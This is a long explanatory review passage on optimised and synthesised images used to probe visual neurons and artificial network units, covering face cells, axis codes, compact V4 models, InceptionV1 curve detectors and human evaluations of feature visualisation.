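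Images that excited one model neuron often suppressed another, and images chosen for one monkey's neurons tended to strongly affect the other monkey's too. Karantzas and colleagues conclude that neurons in an area draw on a shared set of features. For V4, the earlier objection about shared ResNet-50 features also applies, because an image with extreme values for a few of those features will have extreme predicted effects on many neurons, whether or not the real cells share preferences.

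The group found similar pairs of exciting and suppressive images in models of 999 mouse neurons from V1 and two neighbouring areas. These models learned their visual features from the mouse recordings rather than from a classification network, which makes the general finding more convincing. Karantzas and colleagues also cite separate macaque V4 recordings by Gondur and colleagues, where neurons also had both preferred and "anti-preferred" images.

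### What lies outside the receptive field

The surround is a region outside a neuron's receptive field where a pattern shown alone produces little or no firing but can raise or lower the response to a pattern in the centre. Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes per second to its MEI on a grey background and none to either of two surround patterns shown alone. Adding one of these patterns to the MEI might raise the response to 26, and adding the other might lower it to 11.

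The search for an MEI will usually miss this effect. At a fixed total contrast, any contrast in the surround leaves less for the centre, where it raises the response much more. The search therefore tends to leave the surround grey, even if the right pattern there would increase the response. Ding and colleagues cite a finding by Fu and colleagues that MEIs match the receptive field as researchers usually measure it, while the surround influences the response from far beyond the MEI.

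Studies with gratings have found that stripes in the surround suppress a neuron's response more when they are parallel to the stripes in the centre than when they are perpendicular. Fu, Shrinivasan and colleagues, in *Statistics of natural scenes shape contextual modulation in the visual cortex*, asked what happens with more natural patterns. They trained networks on the responses of mouse V1 neurons to natural images and used them to synthesise surrounds. Unlike the usual search, theirs held the centre fixed and adjusted only the pixels around it, to raise the response for an exciting surround or lower it for a suppressive one.

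An earlier version of the work, *Pattern completion and disruption characterize contextual modulation in mouse visual cortex* (2023), reports that surrounds raised the response when they continued the central pattern, as natural scenes tend to do, and lowered it when they broke the pattern up. For example, a curved edge in the centre might produce a stronger response if the surround extends the curve than if it contains an unrelated texture.

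This seems to conflict with the grating studies, since matching stripes also continue the pattern in the centre. But a large field of identical stripes is unusual in nature, so a rule learned from gratings may not apply to the contours and textures of ordinary scenes.

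## Deciding what the image depicts: face cells and face-selective areas

Researchers usually describe an optimised image with a claim such as "this cell encodes faces", which is stronger than the image supports. An optimised image with two dark spots above a pale curve fits two explanations. The cell might respond to that pattern, in which case it would fire to most faces but also to some handbags. Or it might respond to anything the animal takes for a face, whatever the parts look like.

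Expectation makes this worse, since someone who knows that the electrode is in a face-selective region will easily see eyes in a brown smudge. Blind rating, in which viewers describe or score the images without knowing where they came from, reduces this bias. The set also includes images made for other kinds of neuron. Without them, a high score means little, because the generator may put eye-like spots in every image. A classification network can also score the images. The experimenter's expectations don't affect its scores, but it can only assign categories it was trained on, and it may share training data with the generator. A better check is to use the description to predict the cell's responses to new images. If the cell encodes faces, it should respond to unfamiliar faces and not to pictures that nobody sees as faces.

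### Do images evolved by face cells look like faces?

Face cells are neurons in IT that respond more to faces than to other objects, and they cluster in patches a few millimetres wide. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, evolved images for these cells with XDream and asked people what they saw. They measured each neuron's selectivity with the index

FSI = (r_f − r_nf) / (r_f + r_nf)

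where r_f is the average response to faces and r_nf the average response to other objects, both minus background activity. A neuron in central IT counted as a face cell if its index was above 0.5, which usually means that faces evoked more than three times the response to other objects. The group left out a face patch in posterior IT because its cells tend to respond to single eyes. This gave 39 images from face cells, which they compared with 47 from neurons that responded less to faces than to other objects.

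The evolved images drove the face cells about as well as photographs of faces did. One cell fired 26 spikes per second to human faces, 18 to monkey faces and 64 to its evolved images. But in six experiments, people mostly did not see faces in them. Three of the experiments gave these averages:

| Images | Viewers who said there was a face | "Faceness" from 1 to 5 | Spread of clicks on "the mouth" |
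|---|---|---|---|
| Face photographs | 94% | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Stylised faces | 84% | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Evolved by face cells | 19% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Evolved by other neurons | 11% | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 | 2.6 |

The last column is the entropy of the click positions, which is 0 if everyone clicks in the same place. The stylised faces are photographs converted into the closest image the generator could make. Viewers recognised most of them, so the generator's style can't explain why the evolved images scored so low.

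The two sets of evolved images still differed slightly. When viewers chose from five labels that included "face", they chose it 44% of the time for images from face cells and 27% for images from other neurons. If the two kinds of image were equally common, only 62% of the "face" labels would have gone to images from face cells. When viewers chose which of two photographs an evolved image resembled more, they chose dogs slightly more often than faces, even for images from face cells.

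In an open-ended task, viewers described each image in one word, and the scores depended on how the similarity between words was measured. Viewers rarely called a face photograph "face" and instead used words such as "woman" or "man". In the group's word hierarchy, "woman" has a similarity of 0.31 to "face" but 0.63 to "tree". The group therefore compared the descriptions with those of face photographs instead of with the word "face". On that scale, images from face cells scored 0.43 and photographs of other objects scored 0.42, a difference that was not significant. On a second measure, based on how words occur together in text, the images from face cells were slightly closer to faces.

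Bardon and colleagues conclude that face cells respond to visual features that are common in faces, and not to the category itself. Images that drive the cells as hard as faces do without looking like faces are good counterexamples to the category view, and the argument needs nothing more. However, the search was designed to find whatever drives a cell hardest, and any detector can be fooled and still serve to detect its target. The images are therefore strong evidence about what the cells compute, but weaker evidence about what the rest of the brain uses their signals for. Another limitation is that people, not monkeys, judged how face-like the images were, although the same people gave photographs of monkey faces a faceness of at least 3.

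Across natural images, the correlation between faceness and firing averaged 0.44 for face cells and −0.07 for the other neurons. The label "face cell" is therefore a useful summary of responses to natural images, but not of responses to the evolved images, which drew far more spikes than their faceness would predict.

### Predicting face selectivity without faces

If face cells respond to general features, their responses to chairs and clocks should predict how strongly they prefer faces. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, tested this in and around macaque face patches with hundreds of objects. Responses to the non-face objects were graded and predicted how face-selective each site was. They also provided information about the cells' tuning that responses to faces did not. Colour and simple shape properties did not explain why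 responses to non-face objects predicted face selectivity.

The method fits a model of each site using only its responses to non-face objects, then uses the model to predict the site's responses to faces. The model's features come from a network trained to classify objects. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, which applies the same method to objects that look like faces, notes as a weakness that the network's training photographs contained some faces, though not as a category of their own. The network's features are therefore not entirely free of faces.

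*When the whole is only the parts* (Sharma, Vinken and Livingstone, 2023), the preprint of that work, reports that the cells preferred these illusory faces mainly because of their separate parts. A dark hole in a leather belt or a round egg yolk could drive a cell without a face-like arrangement. Even real faces may drive cells partly in this way. For *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, researchers swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between realistic images of macaques and found that the recorded neurons responded mostly to individual features and very little to combinations.

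In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, face-selective neurons in two macaques also responded to the part of a scene where a body implied that a face should be, even when something else was there. A list of local facial features can't explain that response, because it depends on the body below.

### The case for a face-specific code

On the opposing view, the brain first decides whether an image is a face, and analyses it in detail only if it is. Supporters point out that people tell facial features apart best within a whole upright face, and that stimulating a face patch distorts the appearance of faces but not of other objects.

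Shi and colleagues set out to test the two views against each other. They described each picture by 60 numbers taken from AlexNet, a list f, and modelled a cell's response as

r = c · f

The weights c are the cell's preferred axis, the direction in which pictures must change for the response to rise fastest. If face cells use one general code, fitting c to faces should give the same axis as fitting it to other objects.

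The group showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects while recording from two face patches. In one patch, the weights for the two main dimensions of f barely correlated between the face axis and the object axis (0.16 and −0.07). Neither axis explained any of the variation in responses to the other kind of picture. A model fitted to one kind of picture can fail on another for purely statistical reasons, so the group repeated the analysis on AlexNet units, which have a single axis by construction. For these units, the axis fitted to faces did correlate with the axis fitted to objects.

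The timing explains much of the conflict with Vinken's results. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the face axis and the object axis agreed. After that, the face axis reversed in the two main dimensions in 62% of the cells in one patch and 57% in the other. Suppose a cell's early axis is (1, 1), and two faces lie at (3, 3) and (2, 2). Relative to the cell's baseline, its response is 6 to the first face and 4 to the second. When the axis flips to (−1, −1), the responses become −6 and −4, so the second face now draws more spikes. Other objects did not produce the reversal. The group also reconstructed individual faces more accurately from the later responses, which fits a change from detecting faces to telling them apart.

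Vinken and colleagues could therefore be right about the early response but wrong about the later one. In The Transmitter's *switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, Grace Lindsay of New York University concludes more broadly that researchers should give up the strict idea of tuning as a fixed response to select stimuli.

The reversal was robust for individual human and monkey faces, variable for dogs and weaker for illusory faces. It also suggests a test that doesn't depend on human viewers. If images evolved using face cells trigger the reversal, the face patches are processing them as faces. If they don't, that would support Bardon and colleagues.

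### Complexity and gaze

Most evolved images are harder to name than those that resemble faces. Rose and colleagues evolved images at sites on the border of V1 and V2, in V4 and in IT, in more than 250 experiments with two monkeys. Responses in V1/V2 took a median of 10.5 generations in one monkey and 12 in the other to reach half their final level, while those in IT took about 17. Many of the V1/V2 images showed colourless contours, while IT images had features reminiscent of faces, bodies and fruit.

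To check this impression, the group used sets of AlexNet units, each selected for responding to one kind of picture, such as curved lines, faces, buildings or food. Images from IT activated the units for animal-related features more than images from earlier areas did. The results for other categories, such as food, were less reliable. AlexNet is not a fully independent test, because DeePSim was trained on the activity of a closely related network. That could increase AlexNet's object-related responses to all the images, but it doesn't easily explain a difference between areas, because the images for every area came from the same generator.

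The group also measured the complexity of the images without identifying what they depicted, using how far each image could be compressed and how many parts were needed to describe it. A plain grey square, for example, compresses far more than a crowded street. The evolved images fell between these extremes, and were also intermediate compared with standard artificial stimuli and AlexNet's representations. This agrees with Tanaka's "moderately complex" features, but DeePSim rarely produces whole scenes, so the generator is probably part of the reason the images were not more complex.

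Rose and colleagues then found that the evolved images resembled the regions of natural pictures that attracted the monkeys' gaze. They take this as evidence that the neurons encode features that matter for behaviour, but the link is a correlation. Monkeys look at faces and IT contains many neurons that respond to faces, and neither fact shows that one causes the other.

### Single neurons in human patients

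Researchers can record single neurons in people only when doctors have already placed electrodes for medical reasons. In *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects*, Wadia and colleagues (2026) studied 16 adults with epilepsy who had temporary electrodes to diagnose their seizures. The patients looked at hundreds of pictures of faces, animals, plants, words and small objects such as sunglasses (Michigan Public, *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path*, 2026).

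About 80% of the visually responsive neurons in the ventral temporal cortex, the human counterpart of IT, fitted an axis code like the one Shi and colleagues tested. Such a code makes unusually precise predictions about new images. Suppose a neuron's axis is (0.6, 0.8), so that an image at (1, 2) gives a response of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. An image at (1.8, 1.4) may look quite different, but it should also give 2.2 because the change is at right angles to the axis. An image at (2.4, 3.2) should give 4, even if no photograph lies that far along the axis.

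Wadia's group used an image generator to make images of this kind, including some meant to be maximally effective. Varun Wadia says in laSexta's *¿La imaginación tiene límites?* that the code correctly predicted the neurons' responses to these images, which the patients had never seen. This is a much better test than fitting the same photographs more closely, because a neuron that responded only to a category would not be expected to follow the axis beyond the photographs.

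Under an axis code, a neuron's response keeps rising along the axis instead of peaking at a particular picture. The optimised image is the furthest one along the axis that the generator can make, so a generator that could go further would produce a different image. If the neuron is described by its axis, the object in the image, perhaps a distorted face, only indicates the axis's direction.

Wadia and colleagues then recorded from the same neurons while some of the patients imagined objects they had seen. The group found that 43 of the 107 axis-tuned neurons in this task became active again, and that each neuron's response was proportional to the imagined object's position along its axis. They could reconstruct the imagined objects from this activity and still easily distinguish imagining from seeing. Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, call this rare evidence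 from single neurons. The finding supports the axis description because there was no picture whose pixels could have driven the responses.

### Optimised images in human brain imaging

Most studies of the human brain use functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen over several seconds. Each voxel is typically two or three millimetres across and contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. As with an electrode that picks up several cells, the image that activates a voxel most may not be the best image for any of its neurons. Suppose 30% of the neurons respond to eyes, 30% to mouths and 30% to hair. A picture of eyes would activate 30% of them and a whole face would activate 90%, so the search would produce a face even though no neuron responds only to whole faces.

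For this reason, the more face-like images from imaging studies don't by themselves contradict the results of Bardon and colleagues. The imaging signal does reflect the cells' activity, though. *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease in single neuron responses* reports recordings from face-selective sites in two patients, where 161 of 179 visually responsive neurons were face-selective.

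In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* (2021), Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues looked for counterexamples in three brain areas that seem to prefer faces, places and bodies respectively. They scanned four people for about ten hours each, showed each of 185 natural images at least 20 times, and compared 60 models. One of the best models, based on ResNet-50, made predictions for each person that correlated with the responses at 0.82, while people's ratings of how well each picture represented the category correlated at 0.64. The model's correlation within a single category averaged 0.56, so it captured more than category membership.

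The group then ran millions of photographs through the model and synthesised new images. Every image with a very high predicted response was a clear example of the expected category. However, the people in the scanner saw only the original 185 images, so a counterexample that the model underrated would have gone unnoticed. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* warns that a generator's prior may supply the face in such images, yet it found face-like features without using a generator. TRIBE v2's predicted response to the best image was about four times its predicted response to a photograph of a face, but nobody has shown the image to a person in a scanner.

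Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, showed synthetic images to six people. In the main face and body areas, the images designed for a high response produced stronger responses than those designed for an average one, but the difference from the best photographs was not significant. The word area responded more to the photographs. A face area further forward in the temporal lobe responded more to the synthetic images, and did so again in a second session. The images were generated by a version of BigGAN, so they were unlikely to stray far from recognisable objects.

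In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), Shinkle and Lescroart used the Fourier method of 2017 instead of an image generator. They fitted the network Inception V3 to fMRI responses to film clips. Images optimised for single voxels in face areas showed eyes and mouths, but they tested these only in the model. They scanned people only with images optimised for five whole regions. In each of two people, four of the five regions responded most to the images optimised for them. The difference was significant in three regions for one person and only in the fusiform face area for the other. Images based on the average of four people also worked in four new people, with significant results in three regions. The comparison was with images made for other regions, so it shows that the images were selective but not that they produced stronger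 responses than good photographs.

In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, Khosla and Wehbe (2026) trained networks from random weights to predict voxel responses to natural scenes, instead of using features from a classifier. The predictions reached about 65% of the highest correlation that the noise allowed. To name what each model voxel was selective for, they measured how well the parts of a scene that activated it overlapped with parts that people had labelled. The label with the most overlap was heads for the face area and signboards for the word area.

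The names are less precise than they suggest, because an overlap of 4% was enough to count as a match. If a voxel's active region and a labelled head each cover 100 pixels and share only 8, they overlap on 8 of the 192 pixels they cover together, or just over 4%. But the names came from a large list of concepts, and networks with random weights did not yield the same ones.

Khosla and Wehbe then retrained the networks without any images of the preferred category. Most of the selectivity remained, so a model trained without faces still responded more strongly to them than to other images. Khosla and Wehbe conclude that these areas respond to general patterns that happen to characterise faces, much as Vinken and colleagues argue for single cells.

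| Study | What people saw in the experiment | Tested only in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Wadia and colleagues | Photographs and generated images | – |
| Ratan Murty and colleagues | 185 natural images | Screened photographs and synthetic images |
| Gu and colleagues | Selected photographs and synthetic images | – |
| Shinkle and Lescroart | Film clips and images for whole regions | Images for single voxels |
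| Khosla and Wehbe | Photographs of natural scenes | Optimised images and selectivity after training without faces |

The result of training without faces is persuasive about a voxel's average response, but it can't settle the dispute over face cells, because fMRI adds the early and late responses together. A general code that accounts for the early spikes could predict much of the fMRI signal even if the cells later switch to a face-specific code.

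## Working out how a neuron computes its preference

An optimised image can show that a neuron responds strongly to a small dark dot, but not how the neuron produces that response. One possible circuit adds up signals from the middle of the dot and subtracts signals from a ring around it. Another combines signals from four cells that each respond to a different part of the dot's outline. Both circuits would respond strongly to the same dot, so the image only suggests hypotheses about the mechanism.

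Even a complete record of a neuron's responses might not show how the neuron computes them. In the energy model of a complex cell, r = (a · x)² + (b · x)², replacing the filters a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 gives a different circuit with the same response to every image. If a · x is 3 and b · x is 4, the first circuit gives 9 + 16 = 25 and the second gives 24.5 + 0.5 = 25. An experimenter would have to examine the neuron's input cells to tell the two circuits apart.

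A predictive model with millions of weights is almost as hard to understand as the neuron it models. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020), in *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4*, used compressed networks because they could not describe a neuron briefly using models with hundreds of filters. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, went much further, shrinking models of macaque V4 neurons until they could follow the calculation from image to response.

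### Recording, training and recording again

The group alternated between collecting data and training a large model. Their 2023 preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, describes 50 sessions with three macaques, each with a 96-electrode array in V4. A typical session had about 50 neurons and 2,000 images. Some of the "neurons" were probably mixtures of several cells. The model passed each image through the early and middle layers of ResNet-50, fed the result to 25 small networks, and averaged their predictions.

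For some sessions, the group chose images to expose the model's errors. They ran 500,000 photographs through the 25 networks and picked those for which the networks' predictions differed most. If three networks predict 9, 10 and 11 spikes for one photograph and 2, 10 and 18 for another, the second is more useful, because at least two of the predictions for it must be badly wrong. The group also showed "gaudy" images, photographs in which they turned each colour channel fully on or fully off at every pixel.

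The published model outperformed its competitors by more than 30%, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking*. The preprint reported about 50%, and the difference may be partly due to which competitor was used for comparison. In the preprint, the large model explained a median of 60% of the variance in responses, after correction for noise. That is 50% more than the roughly 40% that earlier models typically explained, but a third more than the 45% explained by ResNet-50, the best of them.

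The gain also depended on whose recordings the group used for testing. On the V4 recordings of Bashivan and colleagues, the large model explained 62% of the variance, compared with 60% for ResNet-50. In the group's own recordings, the electrodes stayed in the same place between sessions, so the training data probably included some of the cells later used for testing. Much of the advantage may therefore come from learning about those particular animals' neurons.

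### Compressing the model

The large model had 60 million parameters. A small network trained directly on the recordings fitted the noise and explained only 11% of the variance in new responses, so the group used distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a large one. The large model can generate as much training data as the small one needs. The group collected its predictions for 12 million photographs and trained a five-layer network with 100 filters per layer to reproduce them.

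The group then pruned the network by removing the filters in each layer whose output varied least from image to image, as long as the remaining filters still accounted for at least 90% of the variation in that layer's output. Then they trained the network again. They did this separately for each of 219 neurons, and the finished models had a median of 164 filters. These models explained 55% of the variance, a little less than the large model.

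Cowley and colleagues report that each compact model has about 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer than the original. However, each compact model covers only one neuron, whereas the original covered all of them. The preprint's 219 compact models would together have about 2.6 million parameters, still roughly 23 times fewer than the original. The published paper also reports strong compression for V1 and IT. In mice, *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* found that very deep networks predicted responses no better than shallow ones, although a shallow network can still have many parameters.

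Most of the remaining filters were in the first three layers, with about 50 in each, while the last two layers had only 5 to 10 each. The early filters were similar across the neurons' models. When the group made all the models share their first three layers, accuracy levelled off at around 50 filters per layer, and even 10 per layer were enough to beat ResNet-50. The neurons differed mainly in how their models then combined the shared features, a step the group calls "consolidation".

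Pruning the layers in the opposite order gave the same pattern, though with more filters overall. But a model that outputs a single number has to narrow somewhere, and all the models started from the same five-layer design. This may partly explain why nearly all of them narrowed at the same layer.

### Testing the compact models on neurons

A distilled model reproduces the errors of the model it was trained to imitate, so Cowley and colleagues tested the compact models on 78 neurons in two monkeys. They used models trained on earlier recording sessions to make the images, then showed the monkeys those images in later sessions. Because they could not be sure of recording the same neurons again, they paired each neuron with the model that best predicted its responses to other images.

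For each model, the researchers selected from 500,000 photographs the one it predicted would drive the neuron hardest, and synthesised another image by gradient ascent. The selected photographs drove the neurons about 2.4 times as hard as random photographs did, and the synthetic images about 2.5 times as hard. The models had predicted that the synthetic images would add another 112 spikes per second on average, but the difference between the two was not significant.

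Willeke and colleagues found that their MEIs did beat natural crops, but they searched only a hundredth as many photographs, which may explain some of the disagreement.

The other test used much smaller changes. The group altered the pixels of an ordinary photograph by an average of 4% of the full brightness range, choosing changes that the model predicted would raise or lower the neuron's response. The altered photographs looked much like the originals. Changes meant to raise firing increased it by 84%, and those meant to lower it reduced it by 33%. The two kinds of change were about equally large but had opposite effects, as predicted, so their size alone can't explain the results. This is better evidence for the models than the maximising images, because it tests the neurons' responses to nearly natural pictures.

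In a related test, the group took an effective photograph and blurred the patches that most influenced the model's output. The neurons' responses fell by 46%, compared with 4% when it blurred random patches.

### How the dot detector works

The group then analysed the inner workings of one compact model whose preferred images were full of dots. They confirmed the preference by testing the model on drawn dots. It responded most to about three small dots, each with a radius of 5 pixels in an image 112 pixels wide.

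One might expect such a model to contain a dot-shaped filter, with excitation in the middle and inhibition around it. It had none. To find out where the preference for small dots arose, the group removed one filter at a time and measured how much the model's responses to dots of different sizes changed:

D = Σ(a_i − b_i)² / Σb_i²

Here b_i is the intact model's response to a dot of size i and a_i is its response after the removal, each minus its average over all sizes. Suppose the intact model's responses to a tiny, a small and a large dot are 10, 40 and 10, and removing a filter changes them to 16, 28 and 16. Both sets average 20, so D is (36 + 144 + 36) / (100 + 400 + 100) = 0.36. If removing the filter made all three responses equal, D would be 1.

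D was close to 1 for one filter in layer 4, but below 0.5 for almost all the filters in the first three layers. No single filter in layer 3 was essential, so the preference had to come from several working together. The group removed layer 3 filters one by one, always taking the least important one remaining, and could remove 40 of the 54 with little effect. Of the last 12, six carried out a simple calculation, and the others seemed redundant or weaker.

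The calculation has four steps:

1. Layers 1 and 2 turn the image into maps of simple features. Four of the maps are active at the four rounded corners of the dot.
2. In layer 3, four excitatory filters spread this activity to nearby positions. For a small dot, the four patches of activity overlap.
3. Two inhibitory filters in the same layer respond to long edges.
4. The model adds the six results at each position and sets negative totals to zero. The layer 4 filter then processes what is left.

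Some invented numbers show why the small dot wins. Suppose each corner of a small or large dot contributes 2, each corner of a tiny dot contributes 0.5, and the model subtracts a threshold of 3 before it discards negative totals:

| Image | Corner signals at the best position | Edge inhibition | Total after threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny dot | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Small dot | 4 × 2 = 8 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
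| Large dot | 1 × 2 = 2 | 3 | −4 | 0 |
| Long straight edge | 0 | 3 | −6 | 0 |

The small and large dots each produce a total corner activity of 8. But the corners of the large dot are too far apart for their signals to meet, and its long edges add more inhibition.

The preference for several dots arises in the last layers, which in effect trace the outline of the area that contains dots. About three dots give an outline of the right size. The outline of a single dot is so small that inhibition cancels much of the excitation, while the outline of many dots falls outside the region that the model reads from.

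### From the model to a circuit

The model suggests that a dot-selective V4 neuron is excited by cells that respond to curved corners and inhibited when long edges are present. It also suggests that V4 neurons with very different preferences receive input from the same cells in V1 and V2 but differ in their exact connections.

The preprint offers some evidence that dot-selective V4 neurons exist. The group took the five other models that most resembled dot detectors and tested the neurons that matched them best. All five neurons preferred particular positions, sizes and numbers of dots, though these varied from cell to cell. One responded no more to its synthetic images than to ordinary photographs, perhaps because the electrodes had shifted. The neuron behind the dissected model was in a different monkey and was not tested here.

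These experiments are evidence for the neuron's preference but not for the proposed wiring. Cowley and colleagues suggest testing the wiring by tracing connections and disturbing the circuit. Before that, an experimenter could show a dot-selective neuron four short arcs, placed like the corners of a small dot but with gaps between them. If the proposed wiring is right, the neuron should still respond to the arcs, but less strongly when the same arcs are moved farther apart.

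A more direct test would be to record from V2 and V4 together and look for corner-selective cells whose spikes tend to come just before the V4 neuron's. Silencing the cells that respond to long edges should make the V4 neuron respond more strongly to large dots. In the brain, the inhibition would probably take an extra step through local inhibitory cells, because connections between cortical areas are mainly excitatory.

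The compact models also leave out feedback and mutual suppression between neighbouring neurons, either of which might produce the same preference in another way. In WBHM's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons*, Cowley suggests a link between the dot neurons and primates' interest in eyes. This concerns what the neurons are for, so it could be right even if the corner-and-edge circuit is wrong.

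### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

In an artificial network, researchers can check a proposed mechanism against the network's weights. The best-known early example comes from the Circuits project, a collaboration to work out in detail how vision networks operate, introduced in *Zoom In* (2020). In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied ten units in one layer of InceptionV1 that each seemed to respond to curves at a different angle.

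Images optimised for these units always showed curves, even when the team added a diversity term. But optimisation finds only what activates a unit most strongly, and the unit might also respond weakly to something quite different. So the team tested one unit on a wide range of photographs. It was active for only 11% of them, and many of the photographs that activated it most were of clocks.

To see whether the unit detected clocks or curves, the team multiplied the activity of each unit in the layer below by the weight of its connection to get its contribution. If three inputs have activities of 10, 20 and 5 and weights of 3, −1 and 2, they contribute 30, −20 and 10. The contributions showed that the unit was responding to the curves in the clocks.

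Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's responses. Nearly all the strong responses were to curves, but most responses were weak, and many of the weak ones were to images he had not labelled as curves. The team weighted each image by the size of the response, so that one response of 500 counted as much as a hundred responses of 5. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's activity. The team attributes the rest to misfires and labelling errors, since some images contained faint curves he had missed. That may be right, but 55% alone would be modest support for calling the unit a curve detector.

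Drawn curves gave clearer results because the team could vary one property at a time. The best curve raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The unit responded to curves of many radii, regardless of colour, but responded less to angles than to smooth curves. Barely visible changes in a curve could shift its activation by several standard deviations.

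In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then worked out from the weights how the network builds curve detectors out of units for lines and edges. To test their account, they set the weights of a new network by hand, without training it. Its curve units responded much like the originals over a range of angles and radii, which would be unlikely if they had misread the algorithm.

The optimised images also contained a fringe of short lines at right angles to the curve, which the team could not explain. The fringe might reflect objects such as wheels with spokes, or it might just be a side effect of how the network builds its curve detectors. The image alone is not enough to tell which.

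The ten units left gaps in the angles they covered. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network and found more curve detectors that fill those gaps. Some of them involve units that had seemed uninterpretable, so explanations based only on units with a clear optimised image had missed part of the mechanism.

### Which evidence counts separately?

| Step | Curve units | V4 dot neurons |
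|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | Tested on the units | Made with models, tested on neurons |
| Photographs | Responses across a large data set | Best ones chosen by models, tested on neurons |
| Drawn shapes | Curves and angles | Dots of different sizes, positions and numbers |
| Weights | Read directly | Read only in the model |
| Hand-built replacement | Compared with the originals | None |

The last two steps have no real counterpart in a living brain. Anatomists can map connections in preserved tissue, as in the MICrONS project, but nobody can measure the strength of every connection to a working V4 neuron, or replace its inputs with a hand-designed set to see whether the neuron keeps its preference.

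Cammarata and colleagues argue that if every way of studying a unit gives the same account, researchers are unlikely to be missing something big. This supports treating an optimised image as one line of evidence and basing claims about a unit on agreement among several. For example, one unit in a later layer of InceptionV1 looked like a detector for upward curves, but it also responded at two other angles. Photographs showed that it was detecting the tops of cups and pans.

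Agreement between results is weaker evidence for the dot detector because its synthetic images, the effects of removing its filters and the corner-and-edge calculation all come from one compact model. An error in that model could affect all three. The group also showed real neurons drawn dots, which don't depend on the model's weights, so there is independent evidence that V4 prefers dots. The evidence for the mechanism still comes from a single model.

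## Whether the images explain units in artificial networks

An optimised image explains a unit only if it helps someone predict how the unit will respond to other pictures. In an artificial network, researchers can test this on any unit, with as many photographs as they like. They can also compare how each layer of the network processes an optimised image and a photograph.

### Guessing which photograph drives the unit

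Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used a forced-choice task to measure how much the images help people. On one side of the screen, a participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a unit, and on the other side nine that activate it as little as possible. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant picks the one that activates the unit more, and a guess would be right half the time.

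Each unit was a whole GoogLeNet channel, averaged over all positions. The references were either ImageNet photographs or synthetic images made with the 2017 Fourier method. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs. Without references they were close to chance. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs, and more often very confident when they were right. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with synthetic references and 91% with photographs. When participants saw a single strongly activating image instead of all 18 references, accuracy fell to 64% for a synthetic image and 73% for a photograph.

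People therefore do learn something about a unit from synthetic images, but they learned more from the photographs, which the group had included only as a baseline. Experience with convolutional networks made no significant difference. It also didn't matter much whether the units were random or came mainly from those that Olah and colleagues had picked as easy to interpret, so the selection of favourable examples isn't the main problem. Participants disagreed about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and a few found them exhausting to work out.

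One objection is that natural references have an unfair advantage when the test images are also natural. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of explaining a unit is to understand what it does with natural images. That is reasonable if the aim is prediction, but participants can also do well at the task with a wrong explanation. Suppose a unit detects snow, and most of the snowy photographs in the data set show skiers. The natural references will be full of skiers, and the correct test photograph will probably show one too. A participant who concludes that the unit detects skiers will keep getting the answer right. An optimised image of white, powdery texture would show more accurately what the unit detects, but it would be harder to match with a photograph of a skier.

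### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a second task that can expose this mistake. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who believes the snow unit detects skiers would wrongly choose the copy with the skier showing and the snow covered.

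The experiment covered 18 GoogLeNet units and recruited 323 crowd workers. After quality checks, the main results came from 50 people in each of five conditions:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs, alone or mixed with synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

People did better than chance without references because covering the main object in a photograph usually lowers the activation more than covering a piece of sky. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible gave the right answer 63% of the time. The references therefore helped people very little beyond common sense. Two of the researchers, who knew the task well, also took it and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the crowd workers.

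People no longer did better with photographs than with synthetic images in this task, which fits the suspicion that they had partly been matching things that merely accompany a unit's preferred feature. But they did not do better with synthetic images either, although Olah and colleagues had recommended these because they should separate what causes a unit to respond from what only appears alongside it. The margins of error were three to five points, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage. A square of fixed size also can't cover exactly the feature that matters. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the unit, so the difference may have been too subtle in some trials.

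### Are the units of larger networks easier to understand?

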